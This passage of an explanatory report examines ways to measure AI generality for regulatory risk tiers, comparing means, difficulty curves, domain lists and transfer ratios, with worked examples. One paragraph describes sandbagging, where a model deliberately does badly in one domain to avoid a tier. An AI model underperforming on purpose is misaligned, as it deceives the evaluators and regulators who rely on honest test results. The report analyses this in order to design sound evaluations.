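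The table shows three kinds of average for the invented systems, along with a count of domains at two different levels. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number, so a point gained in one domain fully makes up for a point lost in another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root of the product (the fourth root for four scores). The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, which makes it very sensitive to low scores. For the specialist, with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 1.25.

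| Invented system | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Domains at 2 or above | Domains at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Small generalist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Broad advanced system | 4.5 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4 | 4 |

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the other two means separate the specialist from the small generalist. All three still partly measure capability, since each doubles if a system's scores all double. To measure evenness alone, an evaluator could divide the harmonic mean by the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.63 for the specialist, 1 for the small generalist and 0.99 for the broad advanced system.

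Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to anyone who wants to be more cautious about calling a model general-purpose. For a risk tier, this caution could be dangerous. If one of the broad advanced system's scores of 4 fell to 0.5, its arithmetic mean would be 3.6 but its harmonic mean would be 1.5, below the small generalist's, even though its other three scores would still be expert or near-expert. A developer could exploit this to avoid a tier by making a model do badly on purpose in one domain, which is known as sandbagging. The framework's protocol calls for controlled test conditions partly to prevent sandbagging.

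The choice of mean makes little difference for the real models in the framework's illustration, because most of them have fairly even scores across the four domains. GPT-4o has an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84. OpenAI's o1 has 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so these numbers are useful for testing the method but not as a guide to current AI.

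The choice of threshold matters far more than the choice of mean. Eight of the 15 models qualify as general-purpose by arithmetic mean at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Switching to the geometric or harmonic mean changes none of these classifications, nor any at other quarter-point thresholds from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's mean of 3.90 falls just short of 4.0, although Burden and colleagues describe that threshold as capturing models people would intuitively call general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passes with 4.13. A regulator should therefore expect many disputes about models near the threshold.

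Counting the domains a system passes measures breadth more directly. The result is also easier to explain, because a developer can see which domains the system passed. But a count ignores how far each score is from the threshold. At level 4, a system that scores 3.9 in four domains passes none of them, while a system that scores 4.0 in each passes all four.

A regulator must also choose how many passes to require. Burden and colleagues suggest that three of four might be reasonable, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. Requiring all four would exempt a model with one weak domain. They find that changing the required number slightly can reclassify several models at once. Their charts, however, count six scores rather than four, because comprehension and reasoning each have two parts. A model could pass three of the six with strong scores in only two domains, so the charts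 don't directly test the three-of-four rule.

### Varying how far strengths offset weaknesses

Instead of choosing one mean, an evaluator could see how a system fares under a whole range of them. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does this with the generalised mean, which for scores s₁ to sₙ is:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the system's lowest score, which is the score used for harms that need every skill. Fourati's coherence score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the invented systems, it is about 1.54 for the specialist, 2 for the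 small generalist and 4.47 for the broad advanced system.

Fourati applies the measure to scores from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), which rates models in ten domains of human cognition and takes the arithmetic mean. A score of 100% would match the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. On Fourati's measure, its coherence score is only 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

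Much of that drop comes from the single zero. One zero makes the harmonic mean zero, however good the other scores are. To keep the formula working, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, 10⁻⁶, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A constant of 1% would give about 39%. Whether a model scores 0% or 1% in one domain seems unlikely to matter much to anyone using it, so a measure this sensitive to the difference would be hard to defend in a dispute. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that is identical except for a 30% score in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to roughly 55%.

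As evidence for the measure, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and a benchmark's designers can raise or lower its scores by changing how hard the questions are.

The same problem affects Fourati's second test, which treats 17 benchmarks as if each were a separate ability. In the published scores, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8% against 16.8%). More than half of the gap in harmonic means comes from one very hard mathematics contest, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Neither model could do the contest, so the difference in their scores is almost no evidence about their breadth. Strict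 means make more sense for scores like ADeLe's, which account for question difficulty.

### Newer measures of unevenness

Researchers in 2026 often call uneven ability "jaggedness", and some have tried to measure it separately from a system's average. *ReLE* (2026), an evaluation of Chinese language models, scores each model on 22 dimensions and calculates its "capability inconsistency". This measure is based on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), adjusted so that it doesn't grow without limit for weak models. The unadjusted coefficient is 0.87 for the specialist, 0.11 for the broad advanced system and 0 for the small generalist. Doubling all of a system's scores doesn't change the coefficient, so it can separate evenness from overall level, which the means can't do. *ReLE* presents its measure as a diagnostic tool and notes that other measures of spread,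 such as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, could also work.

When a system's abilities are uneven, its ranking also depends on how much weight an evaluator gives each domain. The specialist and the small generalist tie when all four domains have equal weight. If biology has a weight of 40% and the others 20% each, the specialist leads by 2.6 to 2. If biology has 10% and the others 30% each, the specialist trails by 1.4 to 2. A developer and a regulator could both choose weights that sound reasonable and still disagree about which system ranks higher.

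A list of abilities shows unevenness between kinds of task, but *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) identifies other forms of unevenness. Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a benchmark, extra reasoning steps can lower a model's accuracy, and performance can collapse as problems become more complex. A breadth score therefore describes a system at a particular setting, and the same model might have a different profile if given more time to reason.

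Unevenness across abilities might be predictable during training. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, model training as a limited amount of updating that a developer divides among abilities. They prove, within their model, that if the updates stay concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must differ by at least a certain amount. They predict that early concentration forecasts later unevenness, and that more training on a narrow objective will not necessarily remove it. If experiments confirmed this, a developer could estimate early how broad a system would be, but an outside evaluator would need access to the training process to do the same.

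Recent profiles suggest that today's models tend to share the same gaps. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published in August 2026, estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Two Gemini 3 models have the highest overall estimates, but the systems' profiles have similar shapes. Factual memory, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning is among the weakest. The four domains that Burden and colleagues kept do not include planning, which may partly explain the even scores in their illustration.

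### Who draws up the list

The methods in this section all depend on a list of domains, and these lists vary widely in length and content. The framework for the EU uses four domains, the workplace profiles eight, Hendrycks and colleagues ten, ADeLe 18 and *ReLE* 22. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed and sound processing a tenth of the total score each, while the EU framework includes neither.

Splitting biology into three domains would change the specialist's means as well as its count of domains. If the specialist gets a 5 in all three, its scores become 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. Its arithmetic mean rises from 2 to 3, above the small generalist's, and it now passes a rule that requires three domains at level 4. Its harmonic mean rises only to 1.67, so strict means offer some protection against such splitting, but not against leaving out a domain where a system is weak.

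Finer divisions can also make a system look narrower, even when the model and its answers stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 60% for processing sound, which combines full marks for recognising speech with zeros for rhythm, music and the sounds of words. Fourati shows that the geometric mean of these parts is almost zero. The score for on-the-spot reasoning similarly falls from 70% to 19% with the original weights, or to 5% with equal weights.

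There may be no natural point at which to stop dividing abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a proposal to divide spatial tasks by scale, into centimetres, metres and kilometres, because an agent trained to stitch wounds will fail at planning a city. On that view, an evaluator who lists "spatial reasoning" as one ability has already combined three. Evaluators can also count related abilities separately. Zhou and colleagues found that questions that demand a lot of abstraction also tend to demand a lot of logical reasoning. Both are among the four domains for the EU, so a model that does well in one is more likely to do well in the other, and passing both shows less breadth than passing two unrelated domains.

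A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to the ability it tests. The ADeLe Team used its own index to score 14 benchmarks on whether they measured what their designers claimed. The best scored 40% and nine scored zero. An evaluator who assigned one benchmark to each domain could end up with a list that looks varied but tests much the same thing several times. Rating the demands of individual questions, as ADeLe does, at least makes such overlaps visible.

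In an essay urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team argues that the initial list of dimensions does not matter much, as long as evaluators check how well it predicts performance and keep the dimensions that help. Some evidence supports this. Zhou and colleagues found that 11 broader dimensions predicted success about as well as the full 18, and that six well-chosen ones came close. The team contrasts this approach with the OECD's capability scales, for which experts assign levels to AI systems without this kind of check.

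The argument works for predicting success but not for counting domains. A statistical model that predicts success can ignore a redundant dimension or give it little weight. A rule that counts domains weights every domain equally, so adding or merging entries can change the result even when the predictions stay the same. A list of abilities can also support good predictions of test answers while omitting the abilities most relevant to harm, because the benchmarks may rarely require them.

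A regulator can reduce disputes by fixing the list of abilities before testing and publishing the reasons for each entry. It could also recalculate the result with a few other defensible lists and treat a system as borderline if its classification changes. However, developers can train for a fixed list, and a shorter list makes this easier. Burden and colleagues wanted their approach to be hard to manipulate but expected it to remain relevant for only about two years, after which someone would have to decide again which abilities count.

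## Scoring generality from success at each level of difficulty

If regulators could measure generality without listing abilities, many disputes over what to list would disappear. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021. An evaluator needs only the difficulty of each task and the system's result on it, and can score one system without testing others.

The measure relies on the idea that a gap in a system's abilities will make it fail some easy tasks. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) explains this with two calculators. A pocket calculator fails on numbers with too many digits, but it is still general for multiplication because it can handle everything up to that limit. A calculator that could only multiply even numbers would not be general, because it would fail at 3 × 5 even if it could multiply two six-digit numbers.

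### The agent characteristic curve

An agent characteristic curve plots one system's success rate against task difficulty. To draw one, an evaluator scores each task's difficulty, groups tasks of similar difficulty and works out the system's average success in each group. Burden and Hernández-Orallo use the same kind of curve in their grid world.

Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, then:

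Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5. Capability therefore has the same units as difficulty and shows roughly how far up the scale a system can go. Each level of difficulty counts equally, so capability, like an ADeLe score, does not depend on how many easy or hard questions the test contains.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure generality by how closely a system's successes cluster at the easy end of the scale, which works for a curve of any shape. The steepness of the drop could be used instead if every curve were smooth, but real curves are often jagged. In one of their plots, a computer program's success rate jumps up and down so much that the slope has no clear meaning.

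### Spread and generality

The calculation uses the curve's first moment, M, which multiplies the success rate at each difficulty by that difficulty and adds up the results:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Success on a hard task adds more to M than success on an easy one. Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, if there are equally many at each level. Spread, S, and generality are then:

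S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

A system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability Ψ of 5. The average difficulty of the tasks it solves is 2.5, half its capability, so M is 5 × 2.5, or 12.5. This makes 2M equal to Ψ², and the spread is zero. Any other curve with the same area must include some failures below 5 and some successes above it, which raises both M and the spread.

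A sharp drop in success rate means high generality because a system that is weak in one subject cannot produce one. It would fail easy questions in that subject, so its success rate would start below 100%. To reach the same capability, it would have to solve harder questions in other subjects, which would extend its curve further to the right. This holds for any weak subject, so the evaluator doesn't have to name the subject in advance.

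The table shows four invented curves on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. All four have a capability of 5.

| Curve | Success rate | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Full up to 5, then none | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Gradual fall | Full up to 3, half from 3 to 7, then none | 14.5 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.92 |
| Flat | Half at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
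| Reversed | None up to 5, then full | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

In the gradual fall, the first stretch adds 3 to the area and the second adds half of 4, or 2, for a total of 5. The two stretches add 4.5 and 10 to M, for a total of 14.5, so the spread is √(2 × 14.5 − 5²) = √(29 − 25) = 2.

Generality can also stay the same while capability changes. In *I.G.*, an earlier report on the measure, Hernández-Orallo (2018) plots two curves with the same spread of 0.25 but capabilities of 10.50 and 14.51. Another curve has a capability of 10.50 and a spread of 1.99. In principle, then, a regulator could find two systems that match in either capability or generality but differ in the other.

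The formula allows less room for such differences when capability is near either end of the scale. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, the maximum spread is 7.07 for a system with a capability of 5, but 4.24 for one with a capability of 9. A system that solves every task in the test, or none, has a spread of zero. The score is therefore uninformative for a model that gets nearly every question right. If an evaluator tested the gradual-fall system only on tasks up to difficulty 3, it would look perfectly general.

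### A scale from −1 to +1

Generality has no upper limit, and its value depends on the units of difficulty. Changing the scale from 0–10 to 0–100 would multiply every spread by ten and divide every generality score by ten. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also offer a normalised version, which compares a system's spread with that of a flat curve and a reversed curve of the same capability.

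On a scale from 0 to q, the squared spread is Ψ(q − Ψ) for the flat curve and twice that for the reversed one. The published formula subtracts the flat curve's squared spread from the system's, divides by the difference between the two reference values, takes the square root and reverses the sign. Taken literally, it requires the square root of a negative number for any system more general than the flat curve. But the scores are supposed to run from −1 to +1, so the formula must mean a signed root: take the root of the number's size, then restore its sign. An equivalent procedure is to calculate

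x = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

and take the signed root of x. For the gradual fall, x is 1 − 4/25, or 0.84, and its root is 0.92.

The normalised score depends on where the scale ends. Suppose an evaluator extends the scale to 20 with tasks that the flat system always fails. The system's capability and spread both stay at 5, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.82 because it now does better on the easier half of the test than the harder half. A regulator who used this version would have to keep the top of the scale fixed. Otherwise, a developer could improve a model's score by proposing tasks that no model can do.

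Guessing distorts the results too. If the step system guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions that are too hard for it, it gets a quarter of the questions above difficulty 5 right. Its capability rises to 6.25 and its spread from 0 to about 2.2. Hernández-Orallo's earlier report counts a task as solved only if the system's expected success on it reaches a threshold, such as 70%, which would exclude lucky guesses. The same rule distinguishes a system that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half of the time, though both can have the same flat curve. Applying the rule requires running each task several times.

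### Results for people, animals and machines

The calculation is easy to run. Hernández-Orallo has published code for it, along with data from several of the studies he and his colleagues analysed. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the correlation between capability and normalised generality.

| Test | Subjects | Basis of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation |
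|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | Complexity of the series | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | 8 groups of people, monkeys and neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Share of systems that did worse than the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |

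In the maze study, each person attempted 23 mazes, trying to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. The correlation of 0.03 means that people who could solve harder mazes were neither more nor less general on average. About 13% of participants had negative scores, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of these people used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. With only 23 mazes per person, a few careless mistakes on easy ones could also produce a negative score.

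In the letter-series test, test-takers give the next or missing letter in a sequence. The difficulty of each series was based on its complexity, which combines the length of a computer program that generates the series with the time the program takes to run. More capable people tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. Adding 12 computer programs to the sample lowered the correlation to 0.32.

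Some of those programs are the best evidence that the measure can pick out a capable specialist. Two of them, "repdiff" and "alternate", look for arithmetic progressions. Both scored high on capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series containing arithmetic progressions but failed simple series with other patterns. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, came near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

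The same test shows that a few questions can make a generality score misleading. Several programs gave the same letter for every question, and most of these scored low on generality, as they should. The program that always answered "a" scored higher because "a" happened to be the right answer to a few easy questions.

The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition deserves much less weight. Subjects saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. The data came from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks, but the analysis pooled the people into one group and the macaques into another, so the correlation is based on only eight points. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the experimental setting may have caused the correlation. The images covered a small range of difficulties, so a more capable group would nearly fill the area under the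 curve, leaving little room for spread.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues summarise 13 such correlations, including those for chess programs, orangutans, and the letter-series test with computer programs added. All except object recognition lie between −0.32 and +0.32. In these tests, capability usually predicted generality poorly, although a curved relationship can also produce a weak correlation. None of the AI systems was a modern language model.

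### Choosing a scale of difficulty

The scores depend heavily on how the evaluator defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed this with 419 machine-learning classifiers that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. On this scale, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was −0.32. When they instead measured difficulty by the number of conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the correlation for the same classifiers and flowers was +0.11. The most general classifier was a type of decision tree on the first scale and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, on the second.

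Two difficulty scales can give different answers about which system is more general, even if they put the tasks in the same order. Suppose system A solves everything up to difficulty 6 and half of the tasks from 6 to 8, while system B solves everything up to 1 and half from 1 to 4. Their spreads are 1 and 1.5, so A is more general. Now suppose the evaluator replaces each difficulty with its square divided by ten. The scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the tasks keep their order, but the spreads become 1.4 and 0.75, so B is more general. A regulator would therefore have to justify the distances between levels as well as their order. The same applies to the demand levels that Zhou and colleagues use, since the step from level 1 to level 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

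A generality score also depends on whether difficulty is measured for people or for models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes a question's difficulty for people from a model's expected success rate on it. The two can differ widely. In the word puzzles used in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people found the word "loll" 83% of the time, but language models missed it 98% of the time. This failure lowers the models' generality score if difficulty is based on human results, because "loll" then counts as easy, but it is expected if difficulty is based on the models' own results, because the word then counts as hard.

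A difficulty scale based on one system's own success rates would be useless, because the system's success would fall with difficulty by definition and even a narrow specialist would get a high generality score. Difficulty for humans is a better choice for a regulator who wants to know whether a system will fail where its users expect it to succeed. If difficulty is based on the results of many AI systems, the measure depends on a comparison group, which it was meant to avoid. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used this approach for video games, and they warn that a different set of systems could produce different scores.

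Ideally, an evaluator would rate the difficulty of tasks before any system attempted them, but this is hard for the long tasks that AI agents now perform. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried to predict how difficult agents would find tasks, and its best method's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.399 with actual difficulty. Asking models to rate the difficulty themselves doesn't seem to solve the problem. On the graduate economics exam used in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest were barely related to their own success.

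Difficulty could also be measured by the time a person needs for a task, but that time depends on the task's length as well. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A system that gets each addition right 90% of the time would get the whole exercise right only 35% of the time if its errors were independent, even though no step is harder than a single addition. Zhou and colleagues therefore put length on a separate scale.

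### Variety of subject

A sharp drop in success is evidence of wide competence only if the tasks are varied. If an evaluator tested the invented specialist from earlier sections only on biology, it would solve everything up to its level and look perfectly general. The studies of mazes, letter series and flowers have this limitation. A person with a high score on the maze test can solve many kinds of maze but may do badly at chemistry.

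The invented systems show how the formula relates to subjects. Suppose each system solves every task in a domain up to its level there and none above, and that the test contains equal numbers of biology, coding, planning and persuasion tasks at each difficulty. The specialist, with levels of 5, 1, 1 and 1, solves every task up to difficulty 1. From there up to difficulty 5 it solves only the biology tasks, which are a quarter of the tasks at each difficulty. Its capability is 2 and its spread is √3, or about 1.7, which are the mean and standard deviation of its four levels. The spread is 0.5 for the broad advanced system and 0 for the small generalist, which also match the standard deviations of their levels.

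In this simple case, spread measures evenness, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing which domain each task belongs to. Like other evenness measures, it has the weakness that a uniformly weak system gets a perfect score.

The mixture of tasks now affects the result as the list of domains did before. If 90% of the tasks at each difficulty were about biology, the specialist's spread would fall from 1.7 to 1.2, and the specialist would look more general without having learned anything. The evaluator doesn't need to label the domains, but somebody still has to decide how many tasks of each kind to include. Unlike a list, the measure can reveal a gap that nobody thought to name, as long as some of the tasks fall into it. The evaluator would then need to look at the failed tasks to find the cause of the gap.

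### Curves for language models

Researchers have plotted success against difficulty for language models more often than they have calculated spread. The ability curves that Zhou and colleagues fitted are the closest large-scale application. But a spread calculated from one of these curves would be a poor measure of generality across subjects, because each curve leaves out questions that demand more of some other ability, which are the questions a specialist would be most likely to fail.

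Recent results include curves of very different shapes. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning in the Bangla language, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced correct plans for 96% of easy problems and 69% of hard ones. Success fell with difficulty, as expected, but 69% is still far from zero. Much of the curve therefore lies beyond the hardest problems in the test, and an evaluator could not calculate the model's full spread. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B without extended reasoning, did better on hard problems (67%) than on easy ones (54%) when the task was to recognise problems with no solution.

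*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a steeper rise, with a small DeepSeek model solving 4.5% of low-difficulty problems in Swahili and 35.7% of medium-difficulty ones. On the harder problems, the model almost stopped reasoning and answering in Swahili, perhaps because it worked better in another language. The generality measure would rightly penalise such a model for failing easy problems, but a regulator who saw only the score might think the model was weak in a branch of mathematics rather than in Swahili.

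Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should use this kind of generality score for language models, but their main text does not calculate it for any model. They also use a different formula for spread, which measures how far a system's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes. By that formula, the step and reversed curves in the first table both have a spread of about 3.2, so a system that fails every easy task is rated as general as one that solves them all. The formula also penalises capability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 gets a spread of 6.5, twice that of the system that stops at 5 and slightly worse than the flat curve's. A rule based on this formula would not separate generality from capability, even though the 2021 formula can.

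The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) recommends a simpler approach, reporting how much an agent's accuracy varies between categories of task. This approach requires a list of categories and ignores difficulty. An agent that booked flights reliably but often failed to book hotels would look uneven, even if the hotel bookings in the test were just harder.

Burden and colleagues' framework for the EU, in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also uses a list instead of spread, even though it builds on a 2024 report by Hernández-Orallo and others. For the AI Act's question of whether a model can do a wide range of tasks, a score for each domain is more direct evidence than the shape of a single curve.

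## Measuring transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Ability lists and difficulty curves both summarise how a system performs on tasks the evaluator already has. A system that passes a wide range of these tasks may have learned methods that transfer, or its developer may have trained it on similar material. Either could also explain correlated benchmark scores. ADeLe's demand levels can help predict success on new tasks, but they do not show which explanation is right.

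The distinction hardly matters for a harm that evaluators can test directly, because a system that learned virology from a million pages is as dangerous as one that learned it equally well from a thousand. The distinction matters much more when a risk tier also has to cover tasks nobody has tested.

### Skill relative to experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Playing chess well is evidence that a person learns well in general, because they must have learned the game, but it isn't evidence of this for a chess program, since its programmers may have worked out the strategy themselves. Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve this if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware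 generalisation, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it trains on a task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. A system's intelligence is an average over a set of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one.

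Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task lies from training, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is higher the more a system has to change the simplest rule that fits its training. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point at −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on a test point at −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

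Chollet measures that change using the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If it takes 300 bits to produce this program from the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples, the generalisation difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3.

In an invented example of how the formula works, two systems both reach a skill of 1, so a test of skill alone would rate them equal. The first has priors of 0.1, experience of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its score is 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second began with much more knowledge of the task, so its priors are 0.6. Its experience is 0.3 and its generalisation difficulty is 0.1, which gives a score of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

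A regulator could not use this formula directly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet also thinks fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge.

The formula alone would also be a poor basis for a tier. A system that starts out with expert knowledge of virology gets a low score for virology because it had little left to learn, but a regulator should not treat it as safer for that reason. Measuring learning efficiency could supplement a test of what a system can do now but can't replace it.

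### The g-index

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) turns Chollet's idea into a calculable score, the g-index. The index is named after the general factor, but it scores one system at a time. The system reads an instruction in English and writes a program by connecting ready-made components. An algorithm then compares this program with a reference program and scores the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

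The same comparison measures how unfamiliar a task is. A task's distance from training, Ω, is the distance between its solution and the most similar solution in the training set. For example, a program that searches Google and saves the results has a distance of about 0.30 from one that only searches, and 0.99 from one that replies to messages on Telegram.

For a system trained on one domain, a test task contributes:

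√(e^(12θ) × W × e^(10Ω) / (ρ + E))

Here θ is performance from 0 to 1, W falls as the number of training examples rises, ρ stands for priors, and E is the logarithm of the computation used in training. If there are several training domains, the formula sums one term per domain inside the square root. The g-index is the average over all test tasks.

In the published results, the system with the best performance did not have the best index. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.708 on performance and had an index of 6,390. A version with 345 million parameters performed slightly worse (0.697) but had a higher index (7,903) because it used half as many examples and about 1/46 of the computation.

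These experiments barely test transfer, since the average distance between test and training tasks was only 0.09. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also held priors constant, so the index ignores pretraining, the earlier stage in which a modern language model gets much of its knowledge from large amounts of general text. The constants 12 and 10 are also a problem because they came from trends in the experiments. With these values, raising performance from 0.6 to 0.7 has the same effect on the score as moving the test tasks 0.12 further from training. Other constants could rank the systems differently, and a developer could reasonably ask why a regulator had chosen these.

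### Transfer ratios

In a simpler test, the evaluator trains a system on one domain and measures how much its scores improve there and in domains left out of the training. The evaluator then divides the average gain in the left-out domains by the gain in the trained domain. In the invented example below, both systems start at 40% in every domain and train only on mathematics.

| Domain | High-transfer system | Low-transfer system |
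|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 60% (+20) | 60% (+20) |
| Coding | 52% (+12) | 44% (+4) |
| Planning | 52% (+12) | 41% (+1) |
| Law | 46% (+6) | 38% (−2) |
| Average untrained gain | +10 | +1 |
| Transfer ratio | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A mathematics test could not tell the trained systems apart, but one has ten times the transfer ratio of the other.

*Gym-V* (2026), a set of visual training environments, uses a related measure called transfer breadth, which adds up the gains in other domains and ignores losses. The high-transfer system would score 30 points and the low-transfer one 5. This measure might suit a regulator worried about new abilities, because a system's getting worse at law does not reduce the risk from its getting better at programming.

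Ratios can mislead when the gain in the trained domain is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates a ratio of this kind, the Transferability Index, from percentage gains over each starting score. One model scored +741.5% for reasoning outside mathematics, although it got worse on two of the four benchmarks in that group. Its mathematics scores improved only modestly, and its score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without the planning benchmark, the same results give an index of about −25%. Evaluators should therefore report the separate gains along with any ratio.

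### Training on mathematics and code

Researchers have run many such tests on language models, mostly to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and its developer reinforces whatever produced correct answers. The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training on detailed solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%, while its ability to follow instructions barely changed. After supervised training, the coding score fell to 21.9%, and the score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The two trained models had fairly similar averages in mathematics (53.8% and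 49.8%), so a regulator who saw only those averages would have missed a large difference in breadth.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results less favourable to reinforcement learning. It used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 openly available models with their versions from before this training. The models gained an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost an average of 3.19 elsewhere. The changes elsewhere ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, so the average describes few of the models well.

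Those models differed in many ways besides their training domains, so Hu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They trained a small DeepSeek model on 40,000 mathematics problems, which raised its mathematics scores by 3.13 points and lowered its other scores by 1.81, a transfer ratio of −0.58. When they started from a small Llama model instead, mathematics scores rose by 6.47 points and other scores by 1.41, a ratio of 0.22.

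Transfer was strongest between related domains. Among the 18 existing models, those trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. But models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on knowledge-heavy tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance. This matters for risk tiers because a system that transfers well from mathematics to software may still need specific training to improve at biology.

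Other studies disagree about which domains benefit. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six domains and found that mathematics, code and science gained readily from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables gained little. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained one small Qwen model on four domains separately and found the most interference in mathematics and science. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared statistical guarantees of accuracy and found improvements in nine of twelve pairings of training and test domains. In that study, mathematics was the best domain to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other domains.

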